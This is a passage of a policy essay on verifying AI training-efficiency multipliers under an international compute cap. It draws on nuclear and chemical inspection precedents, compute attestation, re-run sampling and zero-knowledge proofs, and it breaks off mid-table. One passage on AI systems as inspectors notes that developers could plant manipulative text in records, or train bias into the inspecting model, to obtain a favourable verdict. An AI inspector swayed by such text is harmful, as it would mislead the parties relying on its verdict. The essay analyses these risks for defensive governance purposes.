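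Redaction also slowed the analysis. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up when they could talk to more colleagues. In METR's first embedded exercise, only one employee had this access, and he hid the work's progress from his manager for three weeks. Cotra would prefer that developers open all their research to one another, which would make multipliers easy to check but would also reveal their training methods to competitors.

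### Who inspects, and who controls the report

A rival state would trust its own inspectors most, but they are also the ones a developer would most fear. The United States and Russia accepted each other's inspectors under their nuclear arms treaties, but those inspectors counted missiles and warheads and did not need to learn how to build them. An international inspectorate reduces the fear of theft, though its staff are still citizens of some country and may later return there. A private evaluator is quicker to set up, but the company it inspects may control its access or income. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm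 Accenture, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under a treaty, the agreement itself would have to provide the inspectors' right of entry and budget.

Resident inspectors learn how a company works and can notice when a project disappears from its records. They also see far more than they need to and may come to depend on their hosts' goodwill. Visiting inspectors see less, but a company can prepare for a visit if it knows about it in advance. A workable compromise might be to have a resident inspector check that records are complete, without reading the methods, and to send specialists on short notice when something looks inconsistent.

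Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. A declared efficiency multiplier is such a claim. If the agreed report says only "consistent", "inconsistent" or "could not determine", the developer has nothing to redact. The developer should not be able to change the verdict. "Could not determine" should have a consequence, such as a lower compute allowance, because otherwise a developer would gain by obstructing the inspector. The inspector would also need the right to say why the check failed, for example because the developer withheld the logs.

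### How inspectors entered centrifuge plants

Nuclear inspectors have handled a similar conflict for more than forty years. A gas centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of machines, connected in groups called cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel, usually enriched to no more than 5%, could reconnect its cascades to make material for a bomb. Inspectors therefore wanted to see inside the cascade halls, but operators wanted to keep them out because the design of the machines was valuable to competitors and to any state that wanted nuclear weapons.

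The Hexapartite Safeguards Project worked out a compromise between 1980 and 1983. Its six parties were Australia, Japan, the United States, the British, Dutch and German partnership behind the enrichment company Urenco, and two inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom. They chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" rather than keeping inspectors outside the halls and relying on measurements at the boundary, which they had also considered.

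Inspectors still did most of their work outside the cascade halls. They weighed the uranium cylinders entering and leaving the plant, sampled the contents and checked that the amounts balanced. This could reveal missing material, but was weaker evidence that no one had secretly made highly enriched uranium. To check that, inspectors could ask without warning to enter a cascade hall, and the operator had to let them in within about two hours. That gave staff time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild a cascade. Escorts led the inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors compared the pipework with the declared layout and could measure radiation, but the machines stayed closed. At plants of the size the project considered, inspectors could make 4 to 12 such visits a year.

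The IAEA used this approach at Urenco's plants and in Japan. In the 1990s it also began wiping surfaces to collect microscopic particles that show how far a plant has enriched uranium. No publicly known leak of centrifuge designs came from these visits. The most damaging leak came from within the industry before these visits began, when A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, took designs to Pakistan.

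The compromise had to change as plants grew beyond the size that the project had planned for, and the IAEA revised its methods in the 2000s. Brazil, which had not taken part in the project, hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels and argued with the IAEA through much of 2004 about what inspectors could see. They agreed that inspectors could see the piping and connections while the centrifuges stayed covered.

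### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more general rules. Any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host cannot simply refuse, but it can negotiate "managed access", which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld does not involve a violation.

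The Convention also protects the information inspectors learn. States can reject individual inspectors in advance, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. Inspectors have applied confidentiality rules in thousands of routine visits. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the strongest version of managed access was not tested in a real dispute during that time.

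Several of these rules would carry over to AI. A company could hide customer data and unrelated projects, let inspectors choose training runs at random, and allow them to report only whether the multiplier is within the declared limit. Logging off the computers would not work, because nearly all the evidence is on them. The duty to offer other proof is more promising, since a developer that refused to show its code could let the inspector choose saved models from its scaling curve and retest them.

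### An idea is harder to cover than a machine

Centrifuge inspectors could do their job by weighing uranium, the output, while operators kept the performance of each machine secret. The closest equivalent in AI is testing a finished model, which gives its effective compute without revealing how it was trained. Inspecting a multiplier is more like asking Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, to prove how efficient its rotors are.

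The piping that inspectors needed to see was also separate from the machine that the operator needed to hide, but in training code, the lines to hide may be the ones that determine the multiplier. The two-hour rule also depended on piping being slow to change, whereas an engineer can change a settings file in seconds. A time-stamped version history would help only if the developer cannot rewrite it.

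Inspectors can carry a training method out in memory, which is the biggest difference from inspecting a uranium enrichment plant. An hour's walk through a cascade hall does not reveal a rotor's dimensions, alloys and tolerances, and even a state with the drawings needs years to build a plant. An inspector who understands a training method can write it down that evening, so searching bags and notebooks at the exit would not prevent a leak. A rival could then test the stolen ideas quickly and without attracting attention, since Barnett's estimates suggest that many innovations need little hardware to develop.

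### Limiting what an inspector can carry out

The parties could hire inspectors only from countries without a leading AI developer. These inspectors would have less reason to help either side, but few will have trained a frontier model, and those who have trained one probably learned how at one of the companies they would inspect. Their governments may also depend on one of the rivals for chips or security. Letting each side reject candidates would remove the most worrying ones but shrink an already small pool.

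Limits on inspectors' later employment suit this problem because training secrets lose value quickly. If the whole field becomes 2.7 times as efficient each year, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, it would catch up with a 2x advantage in about eight months and a 10x advantage in a little over two years. A two-year ban on working for any AI developer would therefore outlast most single discoveries, but it would also drive away people whose own skills go out of date just as fast. OpenAI already includes cooling-off periods in its rules for assessors. A ban would not stop an inspector from passing on an idea in conversation, which would be nearly impossible to prove.

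Dividing the knowledge among several inspectors offers more protection. One could read the scaling curves with every method replaced by a code name, and another could match the code names to the run logs, without either needing to understand the method. Only a third, checking for hidden switches and undeclared changes, would have to read the code. METR (2026) already restricts information among its staff in a similar way, by giving unreleased models animal code names and showing their outputs only to the researchers on that evaluation. But an inspector may need to see both the code and the curves to notice a discrepancy between them, and Cotra's experience suggests that small, isolated groups overlook things. If the secret is only a few lines long, one inspector could also still see all of it.

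An AI system could inspect the material instead. The parties would load it onto machines in the sealed facility, give it the code, curves and logs, let it issue one of the three agreed verdicts, and then erase it. Unlike a person, it would carry no knowledge of the method out of the facility, and it could compare millions of log entries without dividing them among specialists. METR took a small step in this direction when it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, in its assessment of Anthropic.

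That example also shows the weakness, because the company under examination supplied the tool. A rival would not accept the developer's own model as inspector, and the developer would not let the rival's model read its code without strong guarantees about where the output goes. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to favour one side, and current tests cannot rule that out. The developer could also plant text in its records that manipulates the model into a favourable verdict. Both sides could study an openly published model beforehand, which is fairer but gives the developer unlimited practice at deceiving it. Human inspectors could review a sample of the model's findings, but they would then see some of the method. Both sides would also need proof that the machines ran the agreed model on the developer's complete records.

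## Proving what was computed with hardware and cryptographic evidence

Inspectors, whether people or AI systems, depend on records that the developer could have altered. Hardware and cryptographic evidence, known as attestation, can tie those records to what the machines did. It could support three claims: that a run used no more than the declared physical compute, that a committed recipe produced the finished model, and that this recipe has the declared multiplier. The compute claim is the easiest to support. Researchers have a plausible plan for the recipe claim, but nobody has carried it out at frontier scale. Evidence from the run alone can't establish the multiplier, because a multiplier compares the run with one that used the reference recipe.

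### Counting physical compute

A verifier can calculate physical compute from the chips:

compute = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time

It can also calculate it from the model and its data. For a dense transformer, in which every parameter processes every token, a good approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which would need about 67 days to do that much arithmetic at 40% of their rated speed.

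Comparing the two results is a useful check because the chip count covers all the computation the machines performed, while the model count covers only the computation required to train the declared model. If the chips performed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the declared model accounts for 3.3 × 10²⁶, the developer has to explain the difference. The cause may be innocent, such as failed runs, work repeated after a crash, or intermediate values recalculated to save memory.

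Both counts need agreed rules. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the chip-based count is wrong by about a factor of two if the verifier assumes the wrong format. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the parameters that process each token. The main remaining uncertainty is how close the chips came to their rated speed. A 25% error there changes effective compute by 25%, which is small compared with the gap between multipliers of 3 and 10.

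### Power meters, network taps and chip records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors such as power meters.

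A large cluster's power use is difficult to hide, since an H100 draws up to about 700 watts and 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A meter shows whether the chips were busy, but not exactly how many operations they performed, because the energy used per operation varies with the program and the number format. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best achievable speed and power use as an unsolved problem. Sensors can also help identify the kind of work the chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its technical governance papers describes a classifier that detects training from signs such as memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on the chip.

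Network taps provide more detail. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a design that could fit existing data centres. A glass splitter copies the light in a fibre-optic cable, and a simple device calculates fingerprints of the data and sends only those to the verifier. The developer keeps the data in case the verifier later asks for part of it. To make sure the device leaks nothing else, the developer receives a copy of its output and recalculates the fingerprints. The developer's own equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. The two sides need to agree only that the splitters and other analogue parts are genuine, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

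Network taps where the data centre connects to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. But most training traffic stays inside the building, where the links carry far more data. A verifier could treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit, or sample the internal cables at random. Machines training a model together exchange data at every step, so the verifier could use internal taps to count the steps, then multiply by the compute per step to get the run's total compute.

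Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect a state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. None of these devices can count compute on chips the verifier does not know about. MIRI's summary reports a simulation in which small groups of chips, linked over a network, trained a model past 10²⁶ FLOP. The hardware cost less than $4 billion, and each group was too small to trigger monitoring.

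### Ruling out training in other data centres

A developer could also hide training in a data centre that claims only to serve users. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a way to rule this out without revealing what the machines are doing. The data centre proves that its workload has a property the paper calls compartmentalization, which serving users naturally has and frontier training cannot have. The paper argues that no data centre could pass this test during a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to defeat the test.

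Training does not divide into small, separate jobs the way answering requests does, because each training step depends on the one before it. Answering a request requires only the model's fixed weights and the request itself, which takes up a few megabytes even at a million tokens. A training step requires the weights as the previous step left them, along with the optimizer's state. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is ten terabytes or more, over a million times the size of such a request.

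This would narrow the search for hidden compute but would not replace the count. A data centre generating synthetic data would probably pass, because that is ordinary use of a finished model. A data centre that only produces practice answers for reasoning training would probably pass too. Both kinds of work can count toward the cap, and in the model declaration synthetic data alone took 0.4 × 10²⁶ of the 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

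### Committing to a run and re-running samples

Knowing how much arithmetic the chips performed does not show which recipe they followed. The usual starting point for checking this is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally record fingerprints of the model weights they hold, and the developer later has to show what training produced those weights. A version adapted to efficiency declarations would work as follows:

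1. Before training, the developer commits to its code, data, settings, random seeds and starting weights. These are the same files that it submits to the sealed test.
2. During training, the developer saves the state of the run at regular intervals and sends the verifier a fingerprint of each saved state. The run now consists of segments, each with a fixed start and end.
3. When the run is over and the fingerprints can no longer change, the verifier picks k segments at random.
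4. For each one, the developer loads the starting state, the data and the code onto machines in a secure room.
5. The machines repeat the segment and compare the result with the recorded end state.
6. Only the verdict leaves the room.

If a share p of the segments is false, the verifier catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Segments checked | 10% are false | 1% are false | 0.1% are false |
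|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A developer that used a different recipe for the whole run would fail the first check. The method is less likely to catch a lie that requires falsifying only a few segments. If one of 10,000 segments is false, 300 random checks miss it 97% of the time, so the verifier should also choose some segments deliberately, such as those where the model changed unusually fast.

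The probability depends on the number of segments checked, not their length, so checking shorter segments takes less compute. Suppose the developer divides the eleven-week run on 100,000 chips into 10,000 segments of about eleven minutes. Repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the run's compute, or nearly eight months on 1,000 chips. With 100,000 segments of about a minute each, repeating 300 takes 23 days on the same 1,000 chips. But the developer then has to store 100,000 states. Even for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone would fill 81 petabytes. The developer could store fewer states and recreate the missing ones by re-running the training between them, as long as every re-run gives exactly the same result.

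Rerunning ordinary training does not guarantee identical results. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can vary from run to run. If the verifier accepts approximate matches, a developer may be able to hide changes within the tolerance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips by 1.6% on sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% on sequences of 8,192.

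Hardware faults are harder to remove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The eleven-week run would take about 185 million chip-hours, so it could contain roughly 1,800 to 18,000 errors. If each one changed a different one-minute segment, an honest developer would fail about 5 to 50 of 300 checks. A verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as cheating, and the parties need to agree beforehand on how many failures to expect and how to investigate them. Cankaya warns that a cheater could otherwise dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, and that a verifier that treated every fault as deliberate would soon destroy the agreement.

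The machines that repeat a training segment need access to the developer's secret training method. Cankaya would put three small clusters in a sealed room inside the developer's data centre, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would receive the same input, and a verdict would leave the room only if their results matched. Each side could use fast commercial chips that it does not fully trust by giving them the inputs but not the developer's claimed answer. A compromised chip would then have no false answer to copy. Cankaya suggests that the room could be as small as three server racks. A room that size may be enough to check a model's answers to users, but a rack of 72 H100s would need about a day to repeat a one-minute segment of training on 100,000 chips.

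Re-running samples would show that the production run used the registered files, which the sealed test does not show. It would not reveal a hidden instruction to use a weaker method in small tests, so someone would still have to read the code. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems could do this kind of work on sensitive material and release only a harmless result. It estimates that the technology is one to four years away and notes that the models would need better protection against manipulation.

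### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is the protected area of a chip where confidential computing takes place. It could check every step without repeating any. When a program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer installed. The verifier compares the signed fingerprint with the committed recipe. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

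The signature is only as trustworthy as the key and the company that installed it. If the machines use Nvidia chips, a Chinese verifier has to trust an American manufacturer and, indirectly, the American government. An American verifier has to trust that a Chinese laboratory that has had the chips in its building for months has not broken into one. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind enclaves are acceptable for this kind of monitoring.

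Cankaya advises against relying on any processor that two rival states would both have to trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon. The circuit layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years. Until then, enclaves are better suited to checks between a company and its own government, or to adding protection in the sealed room.

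### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer run the check on its own machines without revealing its training recipe. Software converts the computation into a very large set of equations. The developer then produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them, and the verifier can check this proof quickly without learning the values.

*zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, and it handled networks with tens of millions of parameters. Later systems handled larger models by proving only fine-tuning, in which most of the model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the developer uses forbidden data, skips or reorders an update, or changes a hyperparameter, while the training examples stay hidden. Another system, VeriLoRA, takes about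 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model.

Proving a full training run takes far more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that existing methods multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving the eleven-week run on the same chips would take more than 100,000 years.

Another problem is that most of these proofs hide the data and the weights but not the training process, which is exactly what a developer declaring an efficiency multiplier wants to hide. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that they show that a public algorithm trained the model. The verifier has to know the training process to check the proof.

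### A 2026 proposal for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system to reduce overhead and keep the process private. Before training, the developer writes a specification of one complete training step, including the architecture, optimizer, number formats and data loading. It publishes fingerprints of this specification, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, its machines record fingerprints of six intermediate results per layer at every step, while network taps separately fingerprint the traffic between machines. A public program then checks the developer's hidden values against these records. The proof covers the rounded arithmetic the chips actually performed, whereas earlier systems proved a simplified version.

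The system produces three types of proof.

- **A genesis proof** comes before the main run. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it performed one training step on them according to the private specification. This ties the specification to real hardware, but shows nothing about total compute or how well the recipe learns.
- **Step proofs** cover steps that the verifier selects. Each one shows that the step matches the specification, the recorded fingerprints and the network traffic.
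- **Ex-ante attestations** enforce promises made before training. If the developer promised to stay below a compute limit, each step proof carries a running total and fails when the total exceeds the limit.

The verifier saves work by checking only 4,605 randomly chosen entries in the result of a large multiplication. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about one in 10²⁰. The cost estimates are for a $100 million training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

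| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing repeatable results | 1.6–8.2% of training | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Fingerprinting intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% of training | Estimated |
| About 10,600 proofs, mostly of single operations | $326,000 | Estimated |
| Proof of one complete training step | $14,000, or seven hours on 1,024 chips | Estimated |

The low total cost depends on proving very little of the run. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Proving 1,000 random steps would cost about $14 million and would almost certainly catch a developer that falsified 1% of the run's steps, but it would have only a 1% chance of catching a single false step. Checking total compute is much cheaper, at $15,000 to $25,000, because a larger model, extra data or extra steps would each obviously conflict with the records.

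Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They list thirteen problems to solve first.

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proof methods | Finding a shortcut for checking rounded multiplications; making each checked operation cheaper; proving backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each parameter |
| Repeatable computation | Making attention repeatable with less than 5% slowdown; supporting different makes of chip |
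| Independent evidence | Building an open network tap that is fast enough; matching network traffic to the values in the model; observing traffic inside each server; telling hardware faults from cheating |
| Wider coverage | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across several data centres |
| Software | Converting ordinary training code into the private specification |

Backpropagation is the riskiest part of the design. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model, even one with only a million parameters, using the arithmetic that chips actually use. If such a proof is infeasible, the whole design will have to change. The measured slowdown also excludes tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting individual calculations between chips. The existing settings for making tensor parallelism repeatable reduce network speed by 64–89%.

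A bigger limitation for efficiency declarations is that the design covers only the pre-training of dense models, while many leading recipes use mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. In the model declaration, pre-training accounted for 2.4 × 10²⁶ of the 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The proof also reveals part of the recipe, because the formal version makes the number of steps and the training schedule public. A secret optimizer can stay secret only if the public checking program can already express it, because asking for a new type of operation would give rivals a hint.

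### What a proof of the multiplier would contain

Suppose all of this works, and the verifier knows the run's physical compute and is certain that the committed recipe produced the model. It still doesn't know the multiplier. To show that the multiplier is at most m, the developer has to show that the reference recipe, given m times as much compute, would do at least as well as its own model. If test loss is the measure and C_phys is the physical compute, this means

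loss of the developer's model ≥ loss of the reference recipe at m × C_phys

In the running example, m is 3 and C_phys is 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the reference recipe gets about 10²⁷ FLOP. On the extrapolated curve used earlier, its loss with that much compute is about 2.16. The developer would have to prove that its model's loss is no lower than that. A model with a multiplier of 10 would fail because its loss would be about 2.13. A complete proof has five parts.

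| Part of the proof | Possible evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe and the finished model are fixed | Commitments | Whether the developer has a better recipe |
| This recipe produced this model | Re-run samples or zero-knowledge step proofs | A lie confined to very few steps |
| The run used this much compute | Chip counts, taps or a running total | Compute used earlier to make the data |
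| The model has this loss on hidden text | A zero-knowledge proof of the test | Skills that loss does not measure |
| The reference recipe reaches this loss at m × C_phys | A public training run or a public scaling curve | Errors in extending the curve |

Researchers have made progress on proving a model's loss. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the work required does not grow with the length of training. For a cap, the proof has to give the exact loss, because a proof that the model is at least as good as claimed would not rule out that it is better. Linking the tested model to the committed recipe would stop a developer from submitting weaker weights, though the recipe could include a stage that makes the model do worse on tests.

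The reference run needs no secrecy, but at the cap it would take 33 weeks on 100,000 chips, as calculated earlier. In practice, the proof would therefore rely on a curve that both sides had accepted beforehand. Cryptography can't make that curve more accurate. Even if the proof had only a one in 10²⁰ chance of an arithmetic error, an error of about 0.02 in the loss that the curve predicts at the cap would make the multiplier wrong by a factor of two.

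The developer could instead prove small training runs with both recipes and extrapolate from the results. With the older proof methods, a test at 10²⁰ FLOP would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to prove, or 15% of the capped run's compute, and a test at 10²² FLOP would take 15 times the capped run's compute. A sealed test measures the same thing with little more compute than it takes to train the models. It is more practical to measure the multiplier in the sealed facility, then use commitments and re-run samples to show that the production run followed the same recipe.

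### Why no proof can rule out a better recipe

A cryptographic proof covers only files that the developer has committed to. It can show that a recipe with a multiplier of 3 exists and that a particular run used it, but not that the developer has no recipe with a multiplier of 10, because its researchers may have files they never committed or ideas they never wrote down. For the same reason, the developer can't prove that a registry of recipes is complete, though it can prove facts about every entry.

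Withholding a better recipe may not matter for a single monitored run. If the proof shows that the run used the declared recipe, a better one on another computer did not make that model stronger. The withheld recipe matters when the developer uses it where the verifier can't see. Accounting for all known chips would make it harder to develop such a recipe unnoticed, but by Barnett's estimates, many past innovations needed no more than eight H100s.

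Evidence about withheld recipes therefore has to come mainly from checking the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. MIRI's summary highlights whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it requires no new technology. Searching for hidden chips matters just as much, because a better recipe makes each chip more useful. The unmonitored network in MIRI's simulation, estimated to cost under $4 billion, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP. With a withheld recipe that multiplies training efficiency by 10, that would equal 10²⁷ reference FLOP, which is the entire cap.

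## Why rival states may refuse to make efficiency auditable

Almost every check described so far depends on the consent of the state under inspection. A government can turn inspectors away, forbid its companies to send recipes to a sealed facility, or stay out of any agreement that requires it to admit inspectors or allow recipes to be sent. No government appears to have publicly refused to let a rival audit a training-efficiency multiplier, probably because nobody has formally proposed it. The reasons to expect a refusal come mostly from how states have guarded other secrets, and some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

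### Losing the method

The most obvious reason to refuse is that an inspection could leak the training method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that training efficiency improves 2.7x a year. At that rate, rivals would need about 28 months to match a 10x advantage on their own. If one inspection has a 10% chance of leaking the method, the inspected state loses an average of nearly three months of its lead. With an inspection every six months, the chance of a leak within two years rises to about 34%. A state that fears an unrestrained race might accept that risk, but one that expects the lead to decide a war, or hopes to make it permanent, probably would not.

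The added risk depends on how well the developer keeps its secret now. Amodei thinks that people trying to steal his company's methods may already be succeeding, and an audit can't leak a method to a rival that already has it. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that an inspection doesn't reduce the host's security if a rival's intelligence agencies can be expected to have already found everything the inspection might expose by accident. But a government rarely knows which secrets it has lost, and it couldn't use this argument in public without admitting that its security had failed.

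### What a rival learns from the number

Even if the training method stays secret, an audited multiplier reveals how strong a state is in AI. A rival can estimate a country's chips from trade records, power use and satellite pictures. If it also knew the multiplier, it could work out how strong a model the country could train and how far behind it was. Outside estimates of the multiplier based on public scores are much less informative, since they can differ by a factor of about 100.

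A weak state may fear inspection more than a strong one. Harack and colleagues mention that a state may be bluffing about its power and that an inspection could expose the bluff. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet Union's long-range missile force. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, and the next month the US government announced that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, and many historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one of his reasons.

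Revealing a high multiplier carries a different danger, because it could provoke a rival to attack. Harack and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon might have reason to give it up, to avoid provoking "a desperate last-minute attempt by an enemy to strike first". A state with a multiplier far above its rival's could reasonably prefer to keep it secret for a similar reason.

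Keeping the multiplier confidential gives only partial protection. Under the cap of 10²⁷ reference FLOP, a developer with a multiplier of 10 may perform 10²⁶ physical FLOP. A rival that monitors the data centre can estimate how much computation the run used and divide the cap by it to get roughly 10. The developer could use less than its allowance, but then it would look even more efficient than it is and would have a weaker model.

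### Telling rivals that a gain exists

Rivals who saw a multiplier jump from 3 to 10 would also learn that a large improvement is possible, and they might act on that news quickly. For example, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it did not publish the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek still released a preview of a similar model about ten weeks later.

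The danger is probably smaller than that case suggests. DeepSeek may well have started before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also said that the gains came from reinforcement learning and grew as the model spent longer on each answer, which a multiplier alone would not reveal.

How much a rival learns from the multiplier also depends on how surprising it is. At Ho's best-guess rate of 10x a year, an average developer's multiplier would rise from 3 to 9.5 in six months, so a rival that saw 10 would learn little. At the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured, the same rise would take more than two and a half years, so a 10 would be startling. The risk of revealing a surprising number is a weak reason for secrecy when a company sells its best model, because rivals can see the improvement for themselves, but it is a better reason when the model is for internal use only.

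### Inspectors as spies

Iraq under Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s. Harack and colleagues attribute this to fear that the inspectors would expose the regime's security apparatus and that foreign powers could use the information to attack it. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had inspected for years, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency within weeks. The attackers had their own intelligence, but other governments will have noticed that opening a site to inspectors did not protect it.

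A rival could use a complete list of where a state keeps its AI chips to choose targets. Harack and colleagues expect that militaries that depend on those chips will resist handing over such a list. They suggest monitoring hardware that would confirm what the chips are doing while making them impossible to locate accurately.

This objection applies mainly to counting chips at military sites. Large commercial data centres are hard to hide anyway, and a sealed test can be run far from the machines that use the recipe. Espionage is a bigger problem for inspections of a company's records. The code and logs an inspector needs may be on the same systems as customers' data and government work, so a search for undeclared recipes could expose much that is unrelated to efficiency.

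### Coe and Vaynman's model

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) offers a general explanation from political science for refusals of this kind. The paper starts with the puzzle of why two rivals hardly ever agree to forgo weapons, even though building them often leaves both poorer and in much the same position relative to each other.

Their answer is that the agreement needs monitoring, which can do harm as well as good. Monitoring has to reveal enough to convince a rival that the state is complying, but not so much that the rival gains an advantage in a later crisis or war. Put simply, an agreement is possible only if

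transparency needed to detect cheating ≤ transparency the inspected state can safely allow

When the left side is larger, no level of monitoring is acceptable to both states, so they keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove their main results for a model in which only one side may arm, then show that the results still hold when both may. Their historical evidence comes from Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

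How well monitoring detects cheating and how much else it exposes both depend on the technology. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers without inspectors, because satellites could count silos and submarines. That was enough to detect serious cheating, and it exposed little that the other side did not already know.

Efficiency is close to the opposite case. Verifying it requires a lot of transparency, because evidence that a developer has no better recipe is spread through the company's research, but the state can safely allow little, because a few lines of code may contain most of the advantage. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI under the heading "The Signal and the Secret Travel Together". It adds that some arms-control agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability.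 An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information the monitoring exposes, and how much the verifier can learn on its own. Information about efficiency is about as sensitive as it could be, and a rival can learn little about an unreleased training method on its own unless it has spies inside the company. But better design can reduce how much irrelevant information is exposed. They write that there might be no trade-off if monitoring could show compliance and reveal nothing else. A sealed test that releases only one yes/no answer comes fairly close to that.

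They expect workable trade-offs for most of the agreements they study, after perhaps a few years of serious preparation. But most of their proposals cover rules about what data centres compute. An efficiency audit is harder because the evidence it needs overlaps so much with the training methods to be protected. They also concede that, on a pessimistic reading of history, no agreement has significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute.

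### Which states have most to lose

States with different strengths have different reasons to refuse, because an inspector can take away knowledge of a training method but can't take away a data centre. Suppose one state has many chips, another makes up for having fewer with better methods, and a third is behind on both. The table shows each state's chips multiplied by its efficiency multiplier, before and after one state's method leaks to the other two. The calculation assumes that a state can adopt a better method in full but gains nothing from a worse one.

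| State | Chips | Multiplier | Chips × multiplier | If the chip-rich state's method leaks | If the efficient state's method leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-rich | 300,000 | 3 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 2,700,000 |
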